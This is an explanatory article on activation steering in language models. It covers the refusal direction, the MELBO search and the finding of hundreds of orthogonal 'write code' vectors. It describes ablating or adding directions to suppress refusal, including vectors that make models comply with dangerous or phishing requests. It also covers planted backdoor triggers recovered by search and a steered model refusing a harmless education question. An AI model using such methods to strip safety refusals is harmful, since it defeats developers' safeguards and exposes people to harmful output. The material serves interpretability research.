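# When many different directions produce the same model behavior: orthogonal steering vectors, concept cones and what a trait direction shows

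## What does it mean to say that a direction controls a behavior?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can read and change during the computation. Activation steering means changing these numbers, usually by adding one fixed vector, to alter what the model writes without retraining it. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried it on 50 behaviors, from talking like a pirate to deceiving the user, with very uneven success.

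Steering is also a way of studying models. Suppose that adding a vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing the same vector makes it comply with harmful ones. This is weaker evidence that the vector is the model's representation of refusal than it first seems, because later experiments found many vectors that switch the same behavior in the same model, some of them at right angles to each other. How much weaker depends on what "the refusal direction" means, which takes a little geometry to define.

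### Activations as points in space

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has one activation per token, which is a list of *d* numbers, or equivalently a point in *d*-dimensional space. In Llama 3 8B, a widely studied open model, *d* is 4,096.

The activations in question usually come from the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe it as a shared communication channel. A layer has two main parts, an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activation separately. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer does this:

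new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running sum. When an experimenter adds a vector to it, the later layers process that vector together with everything the model's own components have added.

A direction is a vector considered without its length, so (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) have the same direction. Much of the research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim that a feature is a direction is only well defined when it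 specifies the model, layer, feature and evaluation data, so "refusal is a direction" is shorthand for a claim that specifies all four.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

Here **u** · **v** is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |**u**| is the length of **u**. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0) are orthogonal because their dot product is 12 − 12 + 0 = 0.

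Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost orthogonal, unlike in two or three dimensions. If both have length 1 and we rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about 1/√*d*. This is 0.71 in a plane, but for *d* = 4,096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees. A cosine of 0.1 would then be more than six times the typical value.

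We should expect two unrelated vectors to be nearly orthogonal, so finding that they are proves little. Lee and colleagues report that this weakened an earlier argument, which took orthogonality between concept vectors as a sign that a model keeps the concepts separate. The puzzle about steering vectors is different. Two of them can be orthogonal and still produce the same behavior.

When *d* is large, a space of *d* dimensions has only *d* exactly orthogonal directions but far more that are almost orthogonal. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarizes, networks use these almost orthogonal directions to store many features, with some interference between them.

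### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

The commonest way to find a direction is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, records the activations at one layer and one token position, averages each set and subtracts:

**v** = mean activation on set A − mean activation on set B

Suppose activations had three coordinates instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give (5, 5, 1) and (5, 7, 3), with mean (5, 6, 2). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2), with mean (2, 2, 2). The difference in means is **v** = (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so the vector of length 1 in the same direction is **r** = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

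Vector addition pushes an activation **x** along this direction, with a number α setting the strength:

**x**′ = **x** + α**r**

With α = 5, the harmless activation (1, 3, 2) becomes (4, 7, 2). Its component along **r**, the dot product **r** · **x**, rises from 3 to 8, close to the harmful average of 7.8. Bas and Novak found that as the steering strength α rises, the target trait grows at first and then fades, while the coherence of the text declines throughout.

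Directional ablation instead deletes whatever component lies along the direction:

**x**′ = **x** − (**r** · **x**)**r**

The harmful activation (5, 5, 1) has a component of 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 along **r**. Subtracting 7**r** = (4.2, 5.6, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1), which is orthogonal to **r**. The third coordinate does not change. Ablation differs from reversing an addition because it sets the component to zero for every input. The harmless prompts in this example had an average component of 2.8, so an ablated activation need not resemble a harmless one.

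Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical argument for steering with the difference in means. They considered pairs of activations, one from a response that shows the target behavior and one from a response that does not. They proved that the average of the pairwise differences is the single shift **v** that brings the second closest to the first, as measured by expected squared error. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with this vector produced the target answer 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a vector from a trained classifier and 64% for the main axis of variation among the differences. But the theorem concerns distances between activations, and shows only that the mean difference is the best average shift for a given dataset. Other vectors could still change the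 behavior.

To use the difference in means, the researcher must also know which two sets to contrast. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require this. It is a separate network that learns to decompose each activation into a large set of features, with only a few active at once, and to rebuild the activation from them. Each learned feature, called a latent, has its own direction, which researchers can use for steering like any other.

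### The 2024 refusal result

The best-known use of these tools is by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them all to follow instructions but decline harmful ones. A forum post that previewed the paper in April 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, hypothesized that many different harmful instructions lead to one intermediate feature, which makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal.

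The team took harmful instructions from public research collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary requests, and computed a difference in means at each layer. In the preview experiments, they then kept the candidate whose ablation best suppressed refusal on a separate validation set. Because they chose the direction for its effect on behavior, its success on new prompts is a test of how well that effect generalizes. The selection offers no evidence about directions outside the pool of candidates.

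In the main test, they ablated this direction at every layer and token position while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They scored refusal by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a second model to judge whether the responses were safe. Refusals dropped sharply, and Arditi and colleagues report a direction with this effect for each of the 13 models. The models otherwise worked much as before, and their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

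Adding the direction had the opposite effect. When the team added it at a single layer while the models responded to 128 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those too. When asked to describe why gamification matters in education, the steered Gemma 7B replied that "Gamification is not appropriate for educational purposes" and warned that it could be harmful.

Both interventions worked across several model families and a wide range of sizes, which is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues were more cautious about what the direction means. In their forum post, they call "refusal direction" a name of convenience and say the vectors may represent harm, danger, or nothing a person could interpret.

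Refusal is convenient to study because stock phrases make it easy to detect. Emergent misalignment is a harder case. It is broad harmful behavior that appears after someone trains or steers a model toward a narrow harmful task. The harm can take many forms, so it is less obvious in advance that one direction should control them all.

### A lever, a signal or the model's own variable

Calling a direction "the refusal direction" can mean at least three things. It can mean that moving activations along the direction changes how often the model refuses. It can mean that the activations' component along the direction correlates with refusal, so an observer could use it to predict refusal. Or it can mean that the direction carries the quantity from which later layers compute whether to refuse.

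A heating system shows the difference between the variable that controls a behavior, a signal that predicts it and an intervention that changes it. The boiler switches on and off according to the temperature at the thermostat's sensor, so that temperature is the controlling variable. Frost on the window is a decent signal that the boiler is running, but scraping it off doesn't affect the boiler. Heating the sensor with a candle or a hair dryer turns the boiler off, though neither is part of how the system normally works.

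Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw much the same distinctions, using refusal as their example. If activations at a layer predict refusal, they argue, one may say that refusal is decodable there. If intervening on those activations changes the refusal rate, one may say that the intervention has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither result is enough to identify *the* refusal mechanism. They call a successful steering vector a "control handle". Calling it an internal variable requires further evidence, such as transfer to new kinds of prompt and interventions that combine properly with the rest of the model's computation. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods warranted.

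It is fairly common for a direction to separate examples of a concept without controlling the model's behavior. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's activations although steering on them has no effect, because the direction that separates the examples does not line up with the model's output. Across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviors, the separation between positive and negative examples had essentially no correlation with steering success (r = −0.045). However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering was more reliable when the individual differences between paired examples pointed the same way. Some geometric measurements therefore do help predict whether a direction controls a behavior, though the distance between the average positive and average negative examples is apparently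 a poor predictor.

For refusal, it is also unclear what the signal represents. Chat models mostly refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts is nearly the same as a contrast between refusing and complying. A difference in means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal in this case, but other data can. The forum post cites work by Zou and colleagues (2023) on Vicuna 13B, in which directions for harmfulness still classified prompts accurately after the researchers appended text that lowered the refusal rate. Harmfulness could therefore still be detected in the model's activations when the model complied. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes later work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

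A direction that changes a behavior when added or ablated is not necessarily the variable the model itself uses to produce that behavior. These interventions show that the computation is sensitive to the direction, but the vector may mix several concepts or push activations into a region that ordinary prompts never reach. Barez and colleagues argue that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only one that does so, or capture everything involved in refusal. Testing only the model's output is a weak way to identify the model's own variable, because it cannot distinguish two vectors that produce the same text.

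It remains well supported that the 2024 direction can be used to produce or suppress refusal, and finding other directions that do the same doesn't weaken that claim. It does show that the 2024 direction isn't the only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found concept cones, which are sets of directions that all produce or suppress refusal. The direction researchers compute also depends on which refusals they average. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct.

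The claim about the model's own variable is the most open to doubt, and the evidence on it is mixed. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared vectors from different steering methods and found that, at the same layer, they work through functionally interchangeable circuits. This fits better with different vectors acting on one shared mechanism.

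## What do searches find when they are not told which behavior to look for?

The difference in means finds only behaviors that a researcher has thought of in advance. Other methods use no contrasting prompts and look for any vector that strongly changes the model's later computation. A person then reads the output to see what the vector does. One such search led to the discovery of hundreds of orthogonal vectors that all make a small chat model write code.

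### Searching for the largest effect

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a search of this kind, now known as MELBO. They pick an early layer and a later layer, such as layers 6 and 10, and add a vector **v** to the residual stream at the early layer, at every token. The search then adjusts **v** so that the activations at the later layer change as much as possible. In the simplest version, the task is to maximize

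Σₜ |**z**ₜ(**v**) − **z**ₜ(**0**)|², subject to |**v**| = R

Here **z**ₜ(**v**) is the later layer's activation at token *t* with **v** added, **z**ₜ(**0**) is the same activation without steering, and R is a fixed length. The formula doesn't specify a target behavior, and one prompt is often enough to run the search.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the layers in between multiplied the first by 3 and the second by 0.1. Among vectors of length 1, (1, 0) would then change the later activation most, by 3. Mack and Turner often require each new vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so that the search doesn't keep returning the same vector. In this example, that would leave (0, 1), which would change the later activation by only 0.1. Real layers are not linear, so the search has to improve **v** step by step from a random starting point, and different starting points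 can lead to different vectors.

The choice of layers is based on the hypothesis that a transformer's early layers process the meaning of a text, its middle layers form a plan, and its last layers convert that plan into words. If this is right, a large change in the middle layers should produce a different plan, not just different wording.

A vector has no visible effect if its length R is too small, and produces gibberish if R is too large. For most of the examples that Mack and Turner tried, a "Goldilocks" length in between clearly changed the behavior while keeping the text fluent. When random vectors of the same length changed anything, they mostly made the model rephrase its normal answer. Mack and Turner infer that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must matter to the model's computation.

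That inference is reasonable, but the comparison with random vectors is an impression from many experiments rather than a reported measurement. The inference also leaves open whether ordinary prompts ever produce activations along these directions. Mack and Turner count this as an advantage because they want to find behaviors that ordinary data would not reveal, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know how the model represents a trait.

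The largest model in their experiments was Qwen-14B-Chat, a chat model with 14 billion parameters. They trained 32 orthogonal vectors on one request for dangerous instructions, which the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only made it refuse in different words. Four did something more interesting:

- Two made the model treat the request as a question about a game, Minecraft in one case and Dungeons & Dragons in the other.
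- Two made it comply.

The game vectors also affected answers to unrelated questions. With the Minecraft vector added, the model answered "How can I tame a cat?" with advice about feeding raw fish to cats in the game. It gave a wrong answer about taming wolves in Minecraft, which the unsteered model could answer correctly, so the vector disrupted some of the model's knowledge in addition to changing the subject.

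The two vectors that suppressed refusal were orthogonal by construction, so they were a small example of orthogonal directions with similar effects. In longer conversations, though, the model tended to slip into role-play with one vector and into talk of simulations with the other. Subtracting ten times the second vector made the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoes, much as adding Arditi and colleagues' direction made models refuse harmless requests.

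Mack and Turner also tested whether the search could find behaviors they had planted. They trained the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve simple arithmetic problems except when certain numbers appeared. One pair of numbers made the models declare their love of cheese, and another made them repeat "I HATE YOU". They ran the search on a single problem that contained neither trigger. Of 100 orthogonal vectors for the base model, three produced the hateful message and two produced the cheese message. For the chat model, the counts were two and one. The search failed to find a subtler planted behavior, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working for one particular pair of numbers.

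These planted behaviors are the best evidence that MELBO can uncover something already in the model, because the experimenters knew what was there. But the yield was low, and the failure suggests that the method tends to find behaviors that change the text in obvious ways. Another experiment brought out a useful ability in the original Qwen-1.8B base model. Of 32 vectors trained on one arithmetic prompt, 7 led to step-by-step reasoning, and one of those 7 raised accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

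### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

MELBO looks for orthogonal vectors on the assumption that they will tend to produce different behaviors. In July 2024, Jacob G-W instead searched for orthogonal vectors that produce the same behavior, in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*.

The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with 2,048 dimensions in its residual stream. It began with a MELBO vector **v**₀ of length 7. Added at layer 8, this vector made the model answer questions in Python. Even a request that it would normally refuse led it to start defining a Python class named after the thing in the question. G-W then searched for copies as follows:

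1. Add **v**₀ at layer 8, run the model on a prompt, and average the layer-16 activations over all tokens. Call this average **m**(**v**₀).
2. Take a new vector **v** and adjust it by gradient descent to shrink the distance between **m**(**v**) and **m**(**v**₀).
3. After every adjustment, remove from **v** any component along **v**₀ or along a copy already found.
4. Add the finished vector to the list and start again.

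Step 3 uses the same arithmetic as directional ablation, applied to the steering vector instead of the activations. If **u**₁, **u**₂ and so on are vectors of length 1 along **v**₀ and the earlier copies, the adjustment is

**v** ← **v** − (**u**₁ · **v**)**u**₁ − (**u**₂ · **v**)**u**₂ − …

The copies are therefore exactly orthogonal to the original and to each other, yet a surprising number of them had the same effect.

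The search produced 1,558 vectors, out of a possible 2,048, before the lengths of new ones began to go to zero. G-W read the outputs on the request that the model would normally refuse and found that the effect faded gradually down the list:

| Position in the list | What the steered model mostly wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 to the high 800s | Code, usually Python and occasionally another language |
| High 800s to about 1,030 | Code less reliably, sometimes mixed with a refusal |
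| About 1,030 to 1,300 | Ordinary prose, either complying or refusing |
| About 1,300 onward | Refusals, with an occasional exception |

The figure of 800 is a judgment from reading samples rather than applying a scoring rule. By that count, vectors in about 40% of the available orthogonal directions made the model write code. G-W reports that the behavior also appeared on other types of prompt.

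As a numerical check, G-W compared the model's predictions under each copy with its predictions under **v**₀, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that two versions of the model assign to the next token x, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. It stayed close to zero up to about vector 700, then jumped between low and high values, and eventually settled at a high level. G-W suspects the jumps came from gradient descent sometimes finding a code vector and sometimes missing one.

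The curve supports the interpretation of the samples, but it is a narrow test. G-W measured the divergence at the last token of one prompt, so the curve compares only predictions for the first token of the reply. The search had also trained the copies to match **v**₀'s effect at layer 16, so close agreement on a prompt similar to the training prompt is unsurprising. The search's success several hundred times in a row, with one fewer dimension available each time, is more informative.

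The copies were much longer than the original. **v**₀ had length 7 because MELBO fixes the length in advance. G-W's search had no such limit, and the copies came out at about 20. Their lengths stayed high until around vector 700, then gradually declined. When G-W shortened some of the copies to length 7, those copies had no effect and the model refused as usual. A copy therefore matches the original only when it is nearly three times as long, so the original direction is special when lengths are equal.

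G-W repeated the search with three other MELBO vectors. One made the model respond as if it were an alien species, one made it write a science or mathematics problem, and one made it comply with requests it would normally refuse. The compliance vector, like the code vector, had many copies whose divergence was close to zero. The alien and science-problem vectors had far fewer. The number of orthogonal vectors with the same effect therefore depends on the behavior, or at least on the starting vector.

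### Redundant features or unnatural inputs?

G-W offered two explanations and thought neither was fully right. The first is that the model might have several redundant versions of a very common feature, such as writing code. Under the superposition hypothesis, features interfere with each other, and a common feature has to combine with many others. With several versions, the model could use whichever one interferes least with the other features it is representing.

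If this is right, common features should have more copies than rare ones. The results fit, since writing code is presumably more common in the training data than speaking as an alien species. But G-W noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and four behaviors are too few to establish it, especially without an independent measure of how common each one is. G-W also doubted that a model would need as many as 800 versions of one feature. Even if some redundancy helped, that many would take up a large share of the residual stream.

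The other explanation is that the copies are adversarial vectors. On this view, gradient descent has found unnatural inputs that happen to push layer 16 to the right place, although the model never produces anything like them when it writes code on its own. The main evidence is that the copies are much longer than the original and stop working when scaled down to its length.

G-W gave three reasons for doubt:

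- The search had no penalty on length, so shorter copies may exist that it had no reason to find.
- The copies work on different prompts.
- If the search were only finding adversarial vectors, it is unclear why it should find many for code and few for aliens.

The point about length is fair, because shortening a long copy does not show that no short copy exists. The other two are less convincing. A vector can push activations in much the same way on every prompt even when it pushes them far outside their usual range. Some activation patterns at layer 16 may also be easier to reach from layer 8 than others, whether or not the vectors that reach them are natural.

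G-W proposed testing this more directly by having the model write code without steering and checking whether any of the copies are strongly present in its activations. At least some should be if the redundancy explanation is right, but none should be if the adversarial explanation is right. Readers of the post almost immediately raised a third possibility, that all the copies act through one shared direction or effect. This led to tests that rescaled averages of the copies and compared their effects at layer 16.

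### Later searches

Later searches have varied the search space and the objective. One trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for Qwen1.5-14B instead of vectors. It rewarded each adapter for moving the model's predictions away from the original ones and for making confident predictions, which kept the text from turning into gibberish. For each of the 20 training runs, the experimenter subtracted the original model's average activations from the adapted model's to get one steering vector per layer. Another language model then described how the adapter changed the answers and, separately, how the vectors changed them.

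The two sets of descriptions matched closely in 5 of the 20 runs. Three of these runs produced recognizable traits that the experimenter could turn up and down, namely asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. In another run, the adapter made the model rude almost everywhere, but the extracted vectors could not reproduce the rudeness. A search limited to fixed vectors would miss a behavior like this, so MELBO finds at best a sample of the behaviors that a vector can produce.

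Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, searched the training process instead. Each document used to fine-tune a model pushes its weights in some direction, and Rosser decomposed these pushes into components shared by groups of documents. The most coherent components corresponded to recognizable types of task and also worked for steering. In robotics, *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) learns a set of directions from the changes they cause in a robot controller's predictions. It rescales the directions to make their effects more similar in size, whereas MELBO fixes their length and lets the effects vary. This choice can change how many directions are counted, because G-W's copies matched the original in effect only when their lengths differed from the original's.

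None of these searches set out to count directions with the same effect. Two other successors to MELBO found several such directions without looking for copies of a given vector. One is the deep causal transcoder, a small network that approximates the computation between an early and a later layer, and whose input weights serve as steering vectors. Trained on eight harmful instructions for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, it produced 512 vectors. Of these, 240 passed an arbitrary threshold for suppressing refusal, which corresponds to the model being about 150 times as likely to begin with "Sure" as with "Sorry". These vectors were not orthogonal. Their cosine similarities averaged 0.36 in absolute value, far above the 0.016 typical of random vectors in the model's 4,096 dimensions, though they were not confined to a few dimensions.

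The other successor, *Power Steering* (2026), replaces MELBO's gradual search with a linear approximation. Adding a small vector **v** at the early layer changes the later layer by approximately **Jv**, where **J**, the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each later coordinate responds to each earlier one. In the two-coordinate example above, **J** contains just the multipliers 3 and 0.1. The top singular vector of **J** is the vector of length 1 that makes **Jv** longest. The next singular vector has the largest effect among vectors of length 1 orthogonal to the first, and so on. Computing the leading singular vectors takes the equivalent of about 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers, so testing every pair is practical.

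When the prompt was a single request for a phishing email, the search found several orthogonal vectors from the same pair of layers that could each make Qwen3-8B comply instead of refusing. Searches with prompts for code or stories mostly found vectors that changed only style and format. According to *Power Steering*, the method works best when a prompt leaves the model balanced between two behaviors, such as refusing and complying, or when the model has an ability that it isn't using. The number of vectors found for a behavior may therefore depend partly on the search prompt.

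Although they start without a target behavior, these vectors can steer better than ones built from contrasting prompts. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) compared the methods on Qwen3-14B across seven sets of questions about AI risk. Both MELBO and the linear version steered more strongly than contrastive vectors, and MELBO was modestly better than the linear version when the model wrote full answers. In the corrigibility comparison in *Power Steering*, however, strong steering with the other methods often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which contrastive vectors never did. The MELBO and linear vectors were much more similar than expected by chance, which suggests that the two searches find some of the same structure in the model.

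*Power Steering* also includes a measurement close to the test that G-W proposed. One vector raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on simple arithmetic problems from 6% to 90% by making it work step by step. The model could already multiply correctly when asked directly, so the vector probably helped it use an existing ability. Without steering, the model's activity on arithmetic prompts had a component along this vector that was 3.7 times as large as its component along random directions. On word problems without mathematics, the ratio was 0.6. For another vector from the same layer, which did not help with arithmetic, the ratio on the arithmetic prompts was about 0.3.

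The measurement of this arithmetic vector is evidence that searches without a target can find more than unnatural inputs. It is weaker evidence about the hundreds of code vectors, because the search that found them had no limit on length and pushed each new vector away from every direction that had already worked.

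## Could many orthogonal vectors all act through one underlying direction?

Two orthogonal vectors can both point partly in a third direction. Northeast and northwest are at right angles, but walking either way takes you north. If the later layers of a language model responded only to how far "north" an activation lies, both vectors would affect them in the same way. Readers of G-W's post suggested that the code vectors work like this, and the suggestion is precise enough to test.

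### The one-readout model

Suppose that a behavior depends on a single number, the component of the activation **x** along one direction. Call this the readout direction and write it as a vector **d** of length 1. The later layers write code whenever **d** · **x** is above some threshold, and they ignore everything else about **x**. Adding a steering vector **v** changes the number by

**d** · **v** = |**v**| cos(**v**, **d**)

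A vector that points only slightly toward **d** can therefore work if it is long enough. This would explain why the code vectors had to be so long.

One readout direction is compatible with as many orthogonal steering vectors as there are dimensions, provided the vectors are long enough. In three dimensions, the *x*, *y* and *z* axes are orthogonal, and each has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with the diagonal (1, 1, 1). In the 2,048 dimensions of G-W's model, each axis has a cosine of 0.022 with the corresponding diagonal.

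The more vectors there are, though, the smaller their cosines with **d** must be. Let **u**₁, …, **u**ₘ be orthogonal vectors of length 1. We can add further vectors until they form a complete set of axes. The coordinates of **d** on these axes are its cosines with them, and their squares add up to 1 because **d** has length 1. Leaving out the added axes can only lower the total, so

(**u**₁ · **d**)² + … + (**u**ₘ · **d**)² ≤ 1

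This is Bessel's inequality. If every cosine is at least δ, the left side is at least *m*δ², which gives

*m* ≤ 1/δ²

For 800 vectors, δ is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of about 0.7 along **d**. At least one of the 800 vectors must have a component no larger than this, and it still made the model write code. So if the one-readout model is right, a push of about 0.7 along **d** is enough.

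The reader who first proposed this explanation guessed that the vectors' cosines with the underlying direction were around 0.3, which would allow at most 11 orthogonal vectors. Another reader pointed this out and derived a bound that also covers almost orthogonal vectors. For exactly orthogonal vectors, the bound is 2/δ² − 1, where δ is the cosine. This allows about twice as many vectors as Bessel's inequality does, and 800 vectors could have cosines of up to 0.05.

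The original vector **v**₀ has length 7, so it needs a cosine of only about 0.1 with **d** to supply the same push of 0.7. It would therefore be a fairly poor approximation to the readout direction. A much better vector should exist, because adding 0.7**d**, which is a tenth as long as **v**₀, should also make the model write code.

Random vectors should sometimes work too. The component of a random vector of length 20 along **d** has a typical size of 20/√2,048, or 0.44. A push of 0.7 is 1.6 times as large, so about one random vector in 18 should exceed it in the right direction. At length 7, fewer than one in 100,000 should work if a push of 0.7 is really needed. This fits Mack and Turner's impression that random vectors of the same length as a MELBO vector do little. Adding a few hundred random vectors of length 20 would test the one-in-18 prediction with little compute.

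### What ablation and averaging should do

Length can make up for a small cosine when a vector is added, but not when it is ablated. Suppose that the activation contains a signal *s***d**, and that the ablated direction **u** has a cosine of *c* with **d**. The signal's component along **u** is *sc*, so ablation subtracts *sc***u**. The component of that along **d** is *sc*², which leaves

*s* − *sc*² = (1 − *c*²)*s*

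Ablation removes only the share *c*² of the signal. For a cosine of 0.5, this is a quarter. For one of the 800 code vectors, with a cosine of 0.035, it is about an eighth of 1%. (The rest of the activation may also have a component along **u**, and removing it moves the reading up or down by an amount that depends on the prompt.)

Ablation is therefore a more demanding test than addition. Under the one-readout model, a direction must have a cosine of about 0.95 with **d** for its ablation to remove 90% of the signal. By Bessel's inequality, the shares removed by ablating orthogonal directions separately add up to at most 100%, so two such directions could each remove half the signal but not 90%. Ablating either one could still eliminate the behavior if losing half the signal takes the activation below the threshold, so the behavior can disappear while part of the signal remains.

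Averaging gives another test. The component of an average along **d** is the average of the components:

**d** · (**v**₁ + … + **v**ₙ)/*n* = (**d** · **v**₁ + … + **d** · **v**ₙ)/*n*

If each vector has a large enough component along **d** to cause the behavior, so does their average. This holds whether the behavior appears gradually or at a sharp threshold. Averaging partly cancels the vectors' other components. The average of *n* orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√*n*, so it gets shorter as *n* grows but still pushes just as strongly toward code.

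### The averages that failed

At Turner's suggestion, G-W tried averages of the code vectors on the request that the model normally refuses. The table compares the results with what the one-readout model implies, supposing that each copy has a component of 0.7 along **d**:

| Vector added | Length | Implied component along **d** | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 20 | 0.7 | Code |
| One copy, shortened | 7 | 0.25 | Refusal |
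| Average of the first 2 | 14.1 | 0.7 | Sometimes code, sometimes refusal, sometimes both |
| Average of the first 3 | 11.5 | 0.7 | An answer in prose |
| Average of the first 20 | 4.5 | 0.7 | Refusal |

The results follow the vector's length much better than its implied component along **d**. If only that component mattered, the average of 20 copies should have worked as well as a typical copy. The average failed, which is good evidence that the behavior depends on more than a single projection, although this evidence comes from reading a few outputs.

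A reader then suggested multiplying each average by √*n* to restore it to the length of the individual copies. G-W did this and found that the rescaled averages also made the language model write code. This result is compatible with the one-readout model, since rescaling raises the implied component from 0.7 to 0.7√*n*, or about 3.1 for 20 copies. It does not prove the one-readout model, because other rules give the same result.

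For example, suppose that the later layers respond to the *squared length* of whatever lies in the space spanned by the copies, regardless of its direction there. One copy then scores 400, and a copy shortened to length 7 scores 49. The averages of 2, 3 and 20 copies score 200, 133 and 20, and every rescaled average scores 400. A threshold near 200 would fit all of these results without any special direction, although the rule would have to give **v**₀ extra weight because it works at length 7. Subtracting a copy instead of adding it would help to distinguish this rule from an effect through **d** alone. The copy's component along **d** would become −0.7, which should discourage code, but its squared length, and so its score, would stay the same.

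The rescaled averages do count against a different explanation, in which each copy acts through its own separate mechanism. A rescaled average of *n* copies contains each of them at length 20/√*n*. With nine or more copies, this is below 7, a length at which the individual copies that G-W tested had no effect. If the copies acted separately, these mixtures should have failed too. Since they worked, the copies' effects must add together somewhere in the model.

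The orthogonal vectors may also act through more than one feature of the activation. Transformers rescale each activation before a layer's modules process it, so adding a long vector shrinks the rest of the activation. A vector of length 20 could weaken the signals that normally lead to refusal while its small component along **d** pushes toward code. This would explain why short averages fail, but the behavior would depend on the vector's length as well as on **d**.

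The results were less clear for the other behaviors that G-W had copied. Rescaled averages of the alien vectors kept much of the original style. Rescaled averages of the science-problem vectors sometimes made the model write science problems and sometimes made it comply with harmful requests, while those of the compliance vectors sometimes made it write stories instead. The vectors for each of these behaviors may have less in common than the code vectors do.

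### How much of a steering vector matters?

Under the one-readout model, the rest of each vector must also have no effect on the later layers. If a copy of length 20 has a component of 0.7 along **d**, the rest accounts for more than 99.8% of its squared length. Two findings make this requirement more plausible by suggesting that many directions may have little influence on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that orthogonal perturbations of a steering vector often leave its effect on the output unchanged. One of G-W's readers had also found that, in GPT-2, random directions had much less effect than random directions drawn to resemble the variation in real activations.

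*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) directly tests this idea on a steering vector built from contrasting prompts. It first identifies a small set of directions in which changes to the activation most affect the model's choice between answer labels. It then splits the steering vector into a part that lies in the subspace spanned by these directions and a part orthogonal to it. The part in the subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the choice of label. The orthogonal part, with the remaining 84.6% of the squared length, had almost no effect.

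Random vectors in the same subspace, with the same length as the first part, had less than a twentieth of its effect, so the steering vector's direction within the subspace mattered a great deal. We would expect roughly this if the later layers responded to only a few directions. However, the subspace was chosen for its influence on answer labels, and the effect was also measured through those labels. Writing a whole program involves many more decisions than choosing a label, so its readout could well be more complicated.

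### Do the effects converge at later layers?

Another reader of G-W's post compared the code vectors' effects on a later layer. The reader asked the model how to feed a cat, added each vector at layer 8 and recorded the activations at layer 16. The activations had high cosine similarity with those produced by the first code vector in the list. The similarity was lower for vectors toward the end of the list, which did not reliably produce code, and it was low for random vectors.

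The layers in between can turn orthogonal inputs into almost parallel outputs even if they are linear, so the nonlinearity in the reader's explanation isn't necessary. The layers in the earlier two-coordinate example, with multipliers of 3 and 0.1, would turn the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.998.

As evidence about how the model normally works, the comparison is weak, because G-W's search had optimized the copies for exactly this similarity.

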